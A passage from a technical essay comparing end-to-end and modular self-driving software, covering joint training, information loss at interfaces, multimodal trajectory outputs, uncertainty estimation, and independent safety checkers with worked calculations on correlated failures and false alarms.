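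In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said that established rivals now use deep learning in each component but keep "a lot of hand interfaces" between components.

Joint training is supposed to solve this through the chain rule of calculus. Let $L$ be the error of the final trajectory $y$, $h$ the features that perception produces, and $\theta$ the parameters of the perception layers. Training adjusts $\theta$ according to

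$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}$$

Elluswamy described this in a post quoted by Teslarati, writing that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". The middle factor measures how much a change in the features would alter the plan. A detector with its own training objective usually gets the same penalty for misplacing a pedestrian by a metre whether she is 2.5 m or 10 m from the car's path. Under joint training, the middle factor is large in the first case and close to zero in the second, so training concentrates on the errors that affect driving. Autoware's cut-off at 0.35 would block these gradients. Raising the pedestrian's score from 0.31 to 0.32 changes nothing later in the stack, so the derivative is zero and the planning error does not train the detector to score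 her higher.

Nebot and Berrio Perez draw the same conclusion more cautiously: joint training "in principle" lets a model find intermediate representations suited to the whole driving task. But the chain rule works equally well through several components if the connections between them are differentiable, so this part of the argument counts against hand-written interfaces more than against dividing the system into components. Waymo, for example, describes its learned embeddings as a "rich interface between model components".

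### What a summary can lose

Behind the complaint about lossy interfaces is a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the thing the planner needs to predict, such as whether a pedestrian will step out, $S$ the sensor data, and $Z$ any summary that the software computes from $S$. Then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A summary of the sensor data cannot hold more information about the scene than the sensor data do.

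Suppose half the pedestrians at a kerb face the road, and 50 percent of them step out. The other half face away, and 10 percent of them step out. Overall, 30 percent step out, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether any one pedestrian will. A camera image that shows which way she is facing reduces this to 0.73 bits on average, so it provides about 0.15 bits of information. A box labelled "pedestrian" provides none of this information, so a forecaster that receives only the box can do no better than predict 30 percent for every pedestrian, even with a larger network or more training data.

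The same reasoning applies to driving performance. A policy with access to the sensor data could compute the summary and then do whatever the modular planner does. The best possible policy using the sensor data therefore drives at least as well as the best possible planner using the summary.

This conclusion is weaker than it may seem, partly because the two sides of the inequality can be equal. If the interface had a field for the direction the pedestrian faces, the summary would lose nothing that matters in this example. The inequality also applies inside an end-to-end policy. KE:SAI's network compresses its images into 64 tokens before planning, and the planner cannot recover what those tokens omit, just as a modular planner cannot recover a discarded detection.

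More importantly, the theorem compares the best possible systems, which training may not find. A network that can preserve uncertainty may never learn to do so. Suppose a faint cue changes what the human driver does in one frame out of 10,000, and ignoring it adds 1 m² of squared error in that frame. Averaged over the data, that is 0.0001 m². Reducing the ordinary error in the other frames from 20 cm to 19 cm lowers the average squared error by 0.0039 m², 39 times as much. Training will favour this reduction even if using the cue would prevent a collision.

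Elluswamy acknowledges this difficulty. He estimates that 30 seconds of input from a Tesla's cameras comes to about two billion tokens, which the network must reduce to roughly two, the next steering and acceleration commands. It could easily learn a false connection, for example that shaking tree branches are a reason to brake. The blogger qwagrox raises the same problem with the puddle clip, arguing that a policy might learn to swerve at dark, reflective patches and then also swerve for a sheet of black plastic.

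*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that policies fail to use information they have. The researchers studied policies that imitate recorded driving and policies that learn by trial and error in simulation. To find out what the networks represented, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that tried to predict from a network's hidden features which cell of an 8 × 8 grid a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

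With more training data, the policies became better at discounting distant vehicles. But in simulated near-collisions, the prediction for the vehicle that mattered often came too late. Randomly removing other vehicles, which should have made driving easier, made the policies perform worse, which suggests they were relying on those vehicles in some spurious way. Ordinary scores would not have revealed this, since the policy trained by trial and error covered 99 percent of the distance to its goals.

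These policies received the positions of surrounding vehicles directly instead of inferring them from camera images, so information lost in perception cannot explain the late predictions. When the team corrected a mistaken prediction inside the network, the plan they decoded from its features shifted to a safer path. This suggests the network would have used the information if it had formed it in time. However, a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, and the corrected plans were only decoded from the network's features; no car drove them.

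### When half the drivers go left

Even a policy that represents every relevant fact can fail because of the form of its output. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide road. Half the recorded drivers passed 2 m to the left of its centre and half passed 2 m to the right. A policy that outputs a single lateral position $a$, and minimises squared error, faces the objective

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-2)^2 = a^2 + 4$$

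The average squared error is lowest at $a = 0$, which means steering straight into the centre of the obstacle. The error there is 4 m², compared with 8 m² for copying either group of drivers perfectly. More data would only bring the policy closer to the average of the two groups.

Measuring plain distance instead of squared distance doesn't solve the problem. Every position between the two groups then has the same average error, 2 m, so a safe pass and a crash score the same. If 60 percent of drivers had gone left, minimising plain distance would put the car on the left-hand path, but minimising squared error would still put it only 0.4 m left of the obstacle's centre.

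The policy in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) outputs a single trajectory, so the researchers addressed this ambiguity by giving it navigation commands that specify turns and lane changes. These commands specify which road to take at a fork, but not which side of a fallen branch to pass on.

A policy can avoid the average by outputting a mixture of Gaussians. If the drivers in each group scatter by 0.3 m, the best single Gaussian has its mean on the obstacle and a standard deviation of about 2 m. Its expected negative log-likelihood is 2.12, compared with 0.91 for a mixture with half its weight on each side, so minimizing this loss favors representing both options. The software then has to pick one component, because steering to the mean of the mixture would make the car hit the obstacle.

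A policy can also produce a set of candidate trajectories and score each one. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a network of this type and executes the highest-scoring candidate. In the obstacle example, a left-hand and a right-hand candidate would each score about 0.5, and one through the middle would score about zero. To keep the candidates apart, training usually adjusts only the one closest to what the human did. If every candidate moved towards every demonstration, they would all end up in the middle.

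*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from Waymo, uses a related method. Each trajectory is divided into small steps, and the model assigns a probability to every possible step from a fixed vocabulary. To drive in simulation, the researchers sample 128 trajectories and choose the one with the smallest average distance to the rest, with an adjustment for progress along the route. The chosen trajectory is always one the model proposed, but the rule favours trajectories near the middle of the samples. In the obstacle example, ignoring the progress adjustment, a path 1.7 m from the obstacle's centre is on average 2.03 m from the others, and a path at 2 m is 2.12 m from them, so the rule ranks the closer pass higher.

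Diffusion planners, such as the one KE:SAI use, avoid the average in a less obvious way, because they too can train on squared error. During training, the software adds random noise to a recorded trajectory and the network learns to estimate the original. If the true position is 2 m to one side or the other, and the noisy position is $x$ with noise of standard deviation $s$, the best estimate is

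$$2\tanh\!\left(\frac{2x}{s^2}\right)$$

With noise of 4 m, a noisy position 1 m to the right is weak evidence of which group the driver belonged to, and the best estimate is 0.25 m to the right. With noise of 1 m, the best estimate for the same position is 1.93 m. To generate a trajectory, the planner starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, so a slight initial lean to the right grows until the path passes the obstacle 2 m to the right. Half of all starting points lead left and the other half lead right.

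With any of these outputs, a car can commit to one side at a given moment. But if it replans ten times a second, it could still switch between left and right unless its recent motion influences the next choice.

### Where a policy can hold its uncertainty

The spread of a policy's trajectories is the most visible candidate for measuring its uncertainty, but it is easy to misread. In the obstacle example, every driver may have seen the obstacle clearly, in which case the two groups of trajectories reflect different choices rather than an unclear scene. Conversely, if all drivers slow down beside a parked van because a child might run out, a policy that copies them will produce a narrow spread of trajectories even though the scene is very uncertain. A policy trained on recorded driving learns the variation in what people did, which is mostly aleatoric. This training does not specifically teach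 it to widen its output in kinds of scene it has never encountered.

For epistemic uncertainty, developers can use an ensemble of policies, as Shao and colleagues did with forecasters. With $M$ policies that each give a probability distribution $p_m$, and with $\bar p$ as the average distribution, the uncertainty divides into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

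Here $H$ is entropy, measured in bits as before. Suppose four policies estimate the chance that a pedestrian will cross. If all four estimate 50 percent, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero, so by this measure the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If two estimate 5 percent and two estimate 95 percent, the total is again 1 bit, but 0.71 bits of it are disagreement. More training data on such pedestrians would probably reduce that disagreement.

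Dropout sampling, which McAllister and colleagues proposed for perception, runs a network repeatedly with different parts switched off. It roughly approximates an ensemble and takes less training, but it doesn't save computation while driving, since ten samples take ten passes through the affected layers.

Agreement among policies in an ensemble is weak evidence of safety. If demonstrations pass an obstacle equally often on the left and right, policies trained on squared error would all average the two paths and steer into the obstacle, and with enough data they would agree almost perfectly. Policies trained on the same recordings can also share gaps where those recordings lack examples. Developers need to compare the policies' distributions rather than one sampled trajectory from each, because two policies with identical 50–50 distributions may produce trajectories on opposite sides and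 cause a false alarm.

Side outputs can express uncertainty in terms that people understand. The network that Zheng and colleagues trained predicts a map, the space that objects will occupy over the next three seconds, small static objects and the motion of other road users, all from the same features as the plan. If developers train such outputs as probabilities, they mainly capture aleatoric uncertainty about the predicted quantities, and an ensemble could add the epistemic part. However, the plan does not have to depend on these outputs. An occupancy map could show a 40 percent chance of a pedestrian in the lane while the planned trajectory still passes through the pedestrian's position. Elluswamy calls everything except the control commands "auxiliary". A VLA's written reasons may likewise not reflect what produced the action.

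The hidden features can hold both kinds of uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody thought to name. This is the main attraction of the end-to-end design, but it also makes the uncertainty hard to use, because the features have no units or calibration and a probe can detect only what its designer chose to look for. In 2021, Hawke and colleagues listed "safety under uncertainty" among the open challenges for learned drivers. They argued that a policy must identify when its possible decisions are uncertain, so that a simpler system can take over and stop the car. Developers still have to test whether any of these signals rises early enough before a failure.

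### A robot that did better with less information

By the data processing inequality, discarding information can never improve the best possible system, but it can improve a real one if the discarded details differ between training and use. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* with a wheeled robot that had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed in homes it had never entered. The robot succeeded if it stopped within a metre of the right kind of object.

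Researchers compared three designs for robots that search for objects in homes. The modular learning system recognised objects in the camera image, placed them on a map seen from above, and used a learned module to decide where to search next. The classical system built the same map but always headed for the nearest unexplored area. The end-to-end policy used one network to turn images and depth readings into movement commands. The researchers tested each design 60 times across six real homes.

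| Design | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular learning | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, as the headline comparison gives it | 77% | 23% |
| End-to-end, the version used in all six homes | 48% | 23% |

The last row matters because the widely quoted fall from 77 to 23 percent compares two different policies. The policy that scored 77 percent in simulation failed all ten of its attempts in a real home, so the team chose the one that did best in that home, even though it had scored lowest in simulation, at 48 percent. The chosen policy's own fall, from 48 to 23 percent, is smaller, but the modular system still succeeded about four times as often in real homes.

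Gervet and colleagues attribute the difference to the images, since simulated rooms do not look quite like real ones. An object-recognition model trained on real images fell from a precision score of 0.50 to 0.35 in simulation, and one trained on simulated images fell from 0.45 to 0.10 on real ones. The modular system's search module received the map instead of images, and the map looks much the same in both settings because it leaves out colour, texture and lighting.

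The winning modular system benefited from a map that left out irrelevant detail, but the map also left out uncertainty. Each cell recorded an object category as present or absent, with no probability. Five of the system's six failures in real homes came from depth sensor errors. In one type of failure, noisy readings put a false obstacle in a doorway, and the robot treated the room behind it as closed off. A map that stored probabilities might have led the robot to look again.

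The comparison is less damaging to end-to-end driving than to policies trained in simulation. The modular system's object recogniser had learned from real photographs, while the end-to-end policy had learned to act entirely in simulated homes. Gervet and colleagues note that training on real-world data avoids the gap between simulation and reality, although they considered it expensive and potentially unsafe for home robots. Car companies can record millions of people driving. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that Tesla's first release in China had used no Chinese data, and showed clips of it handling narrow mountain roads. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve had journalists riding in a Nissan in Tokyo four months after it first drove there. Both are companies' accounts of their own successes, and Wayve had four months to collect Japanese data.

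### What more driving data buys

Supporters of end-to-end learning often answer such objections by arguing that, if performance keeps improving with more data, a single network will eventually learn the cues that an engineer would have had to specify. Naumann and colleagues tested a camera-based policy at Nvidia on training sets from 16 to 8,192 hours. Its open-loop error kept falling, but slowly. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the final displacement error from 0.936 m to 0.912 m. They estimated that a further 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and 5 percent about 273,000. The network's size was part of the limit, since a larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours.

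Their closed-loop results were much worse. In two simulated highway scenes with little traffic, the car's average distance before leaving the road stopped improving at about 1 km after 256 hours of training data, and 32 times as much data made no visible difference. They attribute the plateau partly to policies drifting into situations that the human recordings did not cover. A later paper, *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), credits this work with gains in both kinds of test, which does not match what Naumann and colleagues report.

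At the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, Zheng and colleagues found a similar split with over 30,000 hours of data. Open-loop error followed a power law,

$$\text{error} \propto (\text{data})^{-0.188}$$

which means that doubling the data cuts the error by about 12 percent, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. In closed-loop simulation, navigation and efficiency kept improving, but gains in safety and comfort slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 recorded examples. Choosing the data worked better than adding to it. When the team doubled the examples of two difficult manoeuvres and kept the total constant, open-loop error on them fell by 10 to 17 percent, and when they quadrupled them it fell by 23 to 33 percent. This fits the arithmetic of the rare cue, which has little effect on training until someone makes it less rare. Someone also has to know which cases are rare and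 important, and so part of the engineer's work moves from designing the interface to selecting the data.

The most encouraging closed-loop result comes from Baniodeh and colleagues, who trained models on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Failures in simulation fell steadily as they increased training compute. They counted a scenario as failed if the car caused a collision or made far more or far less progress than the human had, so the measure covers more than safety. They also controlled for differences that could skew the comparison, for example by tuning every model to be about equally assertive.

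But their model is not a fully end-to-end policy, because its inputs are the positions, headings, speeds and sizes of road users, a road map and the state of the traffic lights, rather than images. Hawke and colleagues said an interface much like this would limit the value of data, but scale evidently helps a planner behind one too. The images themselves could also explain the contrast with the other two studies. Naumann and colleagues trained on real camera footage and tested in a simulator, so their policy faced Gervet's gap in the opposite direction, from real images to simulated ones. They tried to narrow the gap by altering the training images, but this did not work.

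The Waymo results do offer some support for the complaint about interfaces. The best fit to the training results had the form

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss, $C$ the computing power, $b$ a negative exponent and $L_\infty$ a floor that no amount of computing removes. If the model and its data were unlimited, the floor would be the aleatoric uncertainty that remains given the inputs. A lossy interface raises it. In the kerb example, a forecaster that receives only the box can never get below 0.88 bits, and one that receives the image can reach 0.73. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited set of perception features contributed to their floor, along with the size of the dataset and repeated use of the same examples. They did not train a version on richer inputs, which would have shown how much the interface cost.

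*DriveVLA-W0* describes a comparable result from robotics, a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which robots trained by imitation improved at close to a power-law rate as the variety of objects and surroundings increased. *DriveVLA-W0* itself proposes training driving policies to predict how their surroundings will change as well as to copy actions, because recorded actions alone provide sparse supervision. This would encourage a network to represent a pedestrian even in the many frames where she doesn't affect the steering.

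Few of the companies involved claim that scale is enough. Kendall said that Wayve can't "just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away", and that it needs an architecture that can support a safety case. But he warned that combining a learned system with a rule-based one can produce "the worst of both worlds". Waymo says it has tried the same tools as its rivals, and Thirumalai told Axios that a single end-to-end network on its own fell short of the company's safety standard for a service of its size.

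## The case for a learned driver with an independent checker

Waymo addresses that shortfall by letting large learned models drive and having an independent checker test every trajectory before the car follows it. Checking a plan is easier than making one, because the learned driver has to choose among many possible ways through a junction, while the checker only has to establish whether one proposed way leaves the road, runs a red light or passes too close to somebody. Engineers can write many of these tests as explicit calculations, which stay the same when the company retrains the driver.

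Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) argue in *Autonomous decisions* that collecting data until the driver needs no checker could take too long. They run Mobileye, which sells driving chips and software to carmakers, and they say its target with carmakers is ten million hours between failures. In their example, a system already manages one million hours, and its remaining failures come from 1,000 rare situations, each occurring once in a billion hours. A million cars driving an hour a day would meet one such situation daily. They estimate that finding and fixing the 900 needed to reach the target would take around three years. Their assumptions actually imply more than six years (about 1,000 × ln 10 ≈ 2,300 days), because unfixed situations turn up less often as fewer remain. They concede that nobody knows how the real rare cases are distributed. A checker that measures the distance to whatever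 is ahead can help in a situation nobody has recorded, as long as the system detects the object.

### Four companies' designs

Waymo relies on a few large models. It rejects many small modules because it wants data, not "brittle human priors", to determine what is relevant, and it rejects a single end-to-end network because it considers such a network's decisions too hard to understand. Its "independent onboard validation layer" tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that fail. Waymo has a commercial reason to call this layer non-negotiable because, as Axios points out, the safety standards it urges on the industry favour a company with years of testing and driving data.

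General Motors goes further in its criticism. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), its director of onboard autonomy, writes that guardrails make an end-to-end model safer but leave it hard to inspect and validate. GM's "compound AI" has a shared encoder for the sensor data and decoders that turn the encoder's features into readable tracks and maps. The trajectory generator uses both the features and the decoded outputs. Guardrails then check that the trajectory is physically feasible, stays within drivable space and keeps safety margins. GM intends to derive all its products from this one stack, from basic driver assistance to driverless personal cars.

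Mobileye uses the same name for a more divided system. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, with redundant sensors and hand-written safety rules. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of company slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, includes an end-to-end network in the stack, but only as one redundant component of low reliability. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports plans for about 100 robotaxis in an American city in 2027 and roughly 17,000 within five years.

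Nvidia pairs an end-to-end system with a parallel classical safety stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, according to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. At a Japanese summit covered by 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, Nvidia said that an arbitration layer evaluates the trajectories from a classical stack and a reasoning stack and selects one in real time. For robotaxis, Nvidia offers rule-based guardrails in a software layer that includes its own perception of the scene. Nvidia sells the computers, the operating system and the safety software, and Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* adds that its inspection lab issues certificates to partners who integrate them. The CLA is weak evidence for driverless use because Nvidia describes it as a Level 2 product, which a human driver must supervise.

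### How a checker handles one plan

This arrangement follows the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) applies it to a driving VLA. An advanced controller normally drives, a decision module monitors whether the vehicle leaves a safe region, and a simpler baseline controller takes over if it does.

The checker receives the proposed trajectory, usually a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. It also needs the car's current motion, a map, the state of the traffic lights and an estimate of where other road users are. It can first test whether the tyres and steering could follow the trajectory, then whether the path stays on the drivable surface and obeys the signals. After that it checks the path against every nearby road user, moment by moment.

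For the last test, Mobileye uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules introduced by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a car following another, the standard form of the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration before it responds. The rear car then brakes at $b$ or harder, and the front car brakes at $B$ at most. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b$ = 4 m/s² and $B$ = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 25.7 m. The checker would reject a plan that closes the gap to 22 m.

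RSS assumes the worst case within set limits instead of forecasting what the front car will do, because Mobileye considers predicting human behaviour unwieldy. Without these limits, a car on a street of parked vehicles would have to allow for every possibility and would drive so slowly that it blocked traffic. Mobileye wants regulators to decide how much risk is reasonable and set the limits accordingly.

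In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car carries out the driver's command if it passes every test. Otherwise, it switches to a fallback that keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. The framework also rejects commands that are safe now but would make the trip impossible to complete.

When the checker rejects a plan, the car is still moving and needs another one. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the software looks for a recovery manoeuvre and verifies it before use. A separate set of safety guards then monitors the manoeuvre, and the software returns control to the normal driver once one of that driver's proposals passes again. If no plan passes, the car brakes conservatively, but this last resort has the weakest guarantee because it has not met the standard required of the other plans.

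A fallback is usually meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, such as standing still on the shoulder. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the logic for switching control between systems adds its own failure modes. If the checker rejects one plan, accepts the next and rejects the third, the car could end up switching between braking and driving, which could be more dangerous than using either controller alone.

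### What the checker must find out for itself

The checker needs only the trajectory from the driver. It doesn't need the driver's confidence, because a 22 m gap is too small however confident the driver was. If the driver also supplied several weighted alternatives, the checker could try the next one before braking. If the driver indicated that a merge depends on another car giving way, the checker could test what happens if that car doesn't.

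An arbiter that chooses between two drivers may need a reliable measure of confidence. According to Stellar Moments' summary of a January 2026 keynote by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an evaluator gives control to the learned stack when confidence is high and to the classical stack when it is low. This rule works only if confidence falls in scenes where the learned stack is wrong, because an overconfident network would keep control in those scenes. Nvidia advocates adding high-quality uncertainty estimates to generative driving models, as well as guardrails.

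The checker's formula is exact, but it still needs calibrated uncertainty for its inputs, because the position and speed of everything near the path are estimates with errors. In the example of the following car, suppose perception overestimates the front car's speed as 18 m/s. The required gap drops to 19.5 m, and the checker approves the 22 m plan it should have rejected. If the checker were also given the speed estimate's standard deviation, say 1.5 m/s, it could assume a speed two standard deviations lower. With a correct estimate of 15 m/s, it would then require a gap of 30.8 m.

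A checker with its own perception needs much less detail than a driver does. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes a safety path with reduced perception and planning, built to the strictest automotive safety grade. The main path, which includes all the comfort functions, then does not need that grade. This is much of the design's appeal to engineers, because nobody knows how to certify a network with billions of parameters to that level, while certifying a small program that checks for solid objects near a proposed path is more manageable.

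### One in a million, or eleven

Suppose the driver proposes an unsafe plan once in 10,000 decisions and the checker misses 1 in 100 of these. If the two fail independently,

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

so one unsafe plan in a million decisions gets through. Now suppose a tenth of the unsafe plans come from a sensor failure that blinds both the driver and the checker. Out of a million decisions, 100 plans are unsafe. The checker approves all 10 that come from the sensor failure and misses about 0.9 of the other 90, so about 11 get through.

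| Unsafe plans caused by a shared failure | Unsafe plans approved per million decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 10.9 |

Even a 1 percent share doubles the remaining risk. Once shared failures dominate, improving the checker's rules hardly helps. If the checker missed only 1 in 1,000 of the other unsafe plans, the last figure in the table would fall from 10.9 to 10.1. Ordinary testing could also fail to reveal the problem. An engineer who fed the checker 1,000 unsafe plans while the sensors were working would see it catch about 990 and conclude that it misses 1 percent.

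A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If one plan in a million is unsafe but approved, that happens about once every 28 hours, and at 11 in a million it happens every two and a half hours. Many of these plans would do no harm, because a better plan replaces them a tenth of a second later. But a sensor failure can last for many consecutive plans, so the failures that the driver and checker share are also the ones most likely to end in a collision.

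Mobileye's theory relies on the same multiplication. In its Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme, a primary system proposes an answer, a guardian judges it valid or invalid, and a fallback supplies the answer if the guardian rejects the first one. The combined system can go wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails with probability $\epsilon$ and the failures are independent, the combined system fails with probability at most about $3\epsilon^2$, which is three in a million when $\epsilon$ is one in 1,000. When the systems are not fully independent, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a bound of $3cp^2$ for a majority vote of three, where $p$ is each system's failure probability and $c$ measures how far they depart from independence. The shared sensor failure in the driver-and-checker example corresponds to a $c$ of about 11.

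Mobileye tries to keep $c$ small by separating the sensors. One channel uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* explains that each channel must build a full model of the surroundings. When engineers fuse complementary sensors into a single model, they have no second model to check it against for errors.

GM's published design has less separation. Agarwal writes that the guardrails can use the tracks and maps decoded from the shared encoder, which also supplies the trajectory generator. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the guardrails may miss the pedestrian too. Waymo wrote in 2025 that the same decoder generates trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation", and that readable outputs from its foundation model help validate safety on board. Its descriptions of the validation layer do not include whether the layer has its own perception,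 so outsiders cannot judge how independent it is.

Separate networks can also fail together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that engineers cannot assume neural perception systems fail independently, even when the networks use different data sources. The paper adds that its results do not apply directly to sensors as different as cameras and lidar. These sensors have different physical weaknesses, but a camera network and a lidar network trained on the same streets may both lack examples of the same rare object.

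Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz give a further reason to train the channels separately. In their mathematical example, three sensors are each wrong with probability $\epsilon$, but the camera is much harder to learn from than radar or lidar. A network trained on all three soon does well using the two easy sensors, so the camera affects its score only in the rare cases where those fail. The network then stays at an error of about $\epsilon$ for $1/\epsilon$ times as long as learning the camera task alone would take, which is 1,000 times as long if $\epsilon$ is one in 1,000. Training the channels separately and taking a majority vote easily reaches a much lower error. The example is constructed and uses binary inputs, and real driving networks might not get stuck this way.

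*The Safety Shell* (2023) tested redundant designs in simulated scenarios where faults affected the scene models of both the first and second channels. The two-channel designs still kept the car safe in two of the seven tests. Adding a third channel clearly improved the car's ability to keep driving, despite that channel's limitations.

### The price of false alarms

A checker can achieve a low miss rate by rejecting almost everything. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore measures how much safety the checker adds, how much hazard remains, and how much availability the system loses when the checker intervenes needlessly.

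Because unsafe plans are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct rejections. If the checker wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 safe plans, a million decisions produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most 99 correct rejections. More than nine in ten interventions are then needless, and the checker raises 36 false alarms an hour. To limit false alarms to one every ten hours, it could wrongly reject only one safe plan in 360,000.

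*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) treats needless braking mainly as a matter of comfort, as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Many don't, so past some point, making the checker stricter makes the car more dangerous. If the fallback manoeuvre is itself unsafe once in every 100 uses, the 1,000 false alarms would cause 10 unsafe manoeuvres per million decisions, ten times as many as the independent checker lets through by mistake.

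In simulation, *SafetyNet* (2021) added a rule-based fallback layer to a learned planner, which reduced collisions by 95 percent and close calls by 40 percent but increased passive driving, where the car is too hesitant, by 29.5 percent. Discomfort braking fell by 92 percent, so a checker does not have to make the ride rougher. In the simulations in *The Safety Shell*, by contrast, the RSS-based design had to brake at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop, and couldn't continue in any test where an object stayed in front of the car. These results suggest that the quality of the fallback plan matters about as much as the test that triggers it.

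### When the checker is also learned

Fixed rules handle legitimate exceptions poorly. A checker that forbids the oncoming lane would reject the sensible path around the puddle in Elluswamy's clip. Engineers could add an exception for obstructions, but the checker would then have to recognise an obstruction and judge whether enough of the oncoming lane is visible. Developers turned to learned drivers to make those judgements.

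Waymo's checker is a validation layer that tests hard limits but is itself AI-based, incorporating reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Using learning in the checker could reduce false alarms, but it also brings back some of the opacity that led Waymo to add the layer. An unusual scene could mislead both the driver and the checker if they learned from similar data. Nvidia stresses deterministic rules instead, though learned perception may still supply their inputs.

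*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) discusses the same problem for AI systems in general. It recommends monitoring methods that are as uncorrelated as possible with the training methods, since the monitor is meant to catch what training failed to remove. For a car, that favours using different sensors, different training data and a different team for the checker, and it counts against distilling the driver and checker from the same large model. Some researchers check other properties of the driver. For example, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a VLA's written reasons match its trajectory.

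### What a record of rejections can tell an auditor

A checker lists the occasions when the policy proposed a plan that broke a stated limit, which an end-to-end policy alone does not do. *SafetyNet* reports such a list. The main causes of rejection were trajectories that left the drivable surface, hit the predicted path of another road user, left an impossible gap, required impossible steering or touched a fixed obstacle. An auditor could use the list to check whether rejections cluster at night or at a particular junction. One case, in which the car drove close to the dividing line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, exposed an implementation fault.

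The record shows which limit the plan broke but not why the driver proposed it. *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* quotes Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, as saying that finding where an end-to-end system went wrong is "just short of impossible". A log entry that reads "left drivable surface" narrows the search to a moment and a scene, but engineers still have to explain why the network proposed that plan. That supports Agarwal's complaint about guardrails.

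The record also omits the most important cases, the unsafe plans that the checker approves. In the example with shared sensor failures, the record would contain 89 of every 100 unsafe plans, and the 11 that the car carried out would appear as ordinary approvals. Investigators could find them only if the car also stored the approved plans, the margin by which each one passed, and the raw sensor data behind the checker's inputs.

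A drop in rejections may not mean that the system is safer. Suppose a company uses the log of rejected plans to retrain the driver, and this eliminates 90 percent of the unsafe plans that the checker catches but none of those it misses. The log would shrink by 90 percent, but just as many unsafe plans would reach the road. Auditors would need to test the checker separately after each retraining, introducing faults into the sensors as well as the plans.

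## Whether passing uncertainty forward improves planning

Carrying uncertainty through a modular stack takes work, which is worthwhile only if the car then drives better. A fair test would keep the planner fixed, change only the uncertainty it receives, and run in closed loop. Shah and colleagues come closest to this. They gave the same planner forecasts from HAICU, which can use class probabilities, and from Trajectron++, which shares most of HAICU's design but can't use them. Both output a mixture of Gaussians for each road user.

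The team trained both networks on the Tokyo scenes that keep the raw class probabilities, then tested them in nuPlan, a public closed-loop benchmark, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. As a baseline, they added a forecaster that projects every road user forward in a straight line at its current velocity, with a standard deviation of 14 cm at every future moment.

### A keep-out region around every forecast

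The planner follows a reference route while keeping the car outside a region around each nearby vehicle at ten future moments. It makes a separate plan for each predicted behaviour, but all the plans start with the same command because the car has to act before it is clear which behaviour will occur.

Let $x$ be the centre of the car and $o$ the centre of another vehicle. If both are rectangles pointing the same way, they overlap exactly when their centres are within a distance $R_1$ lengthwise and $R_2$ sideways:

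$$x - o \in \mathcal{R} = \{\, r : |r_1| \le R_1,\ |r_2| \le R_2 \,\}$$

For two cars 4.8 m long and 1.9 m wide, $R_1$ is 4.8 m and $R_2$ is 1.9 m. The forecaster does not know $o$ exactly and describes it with a Gaussian of mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The ellipse

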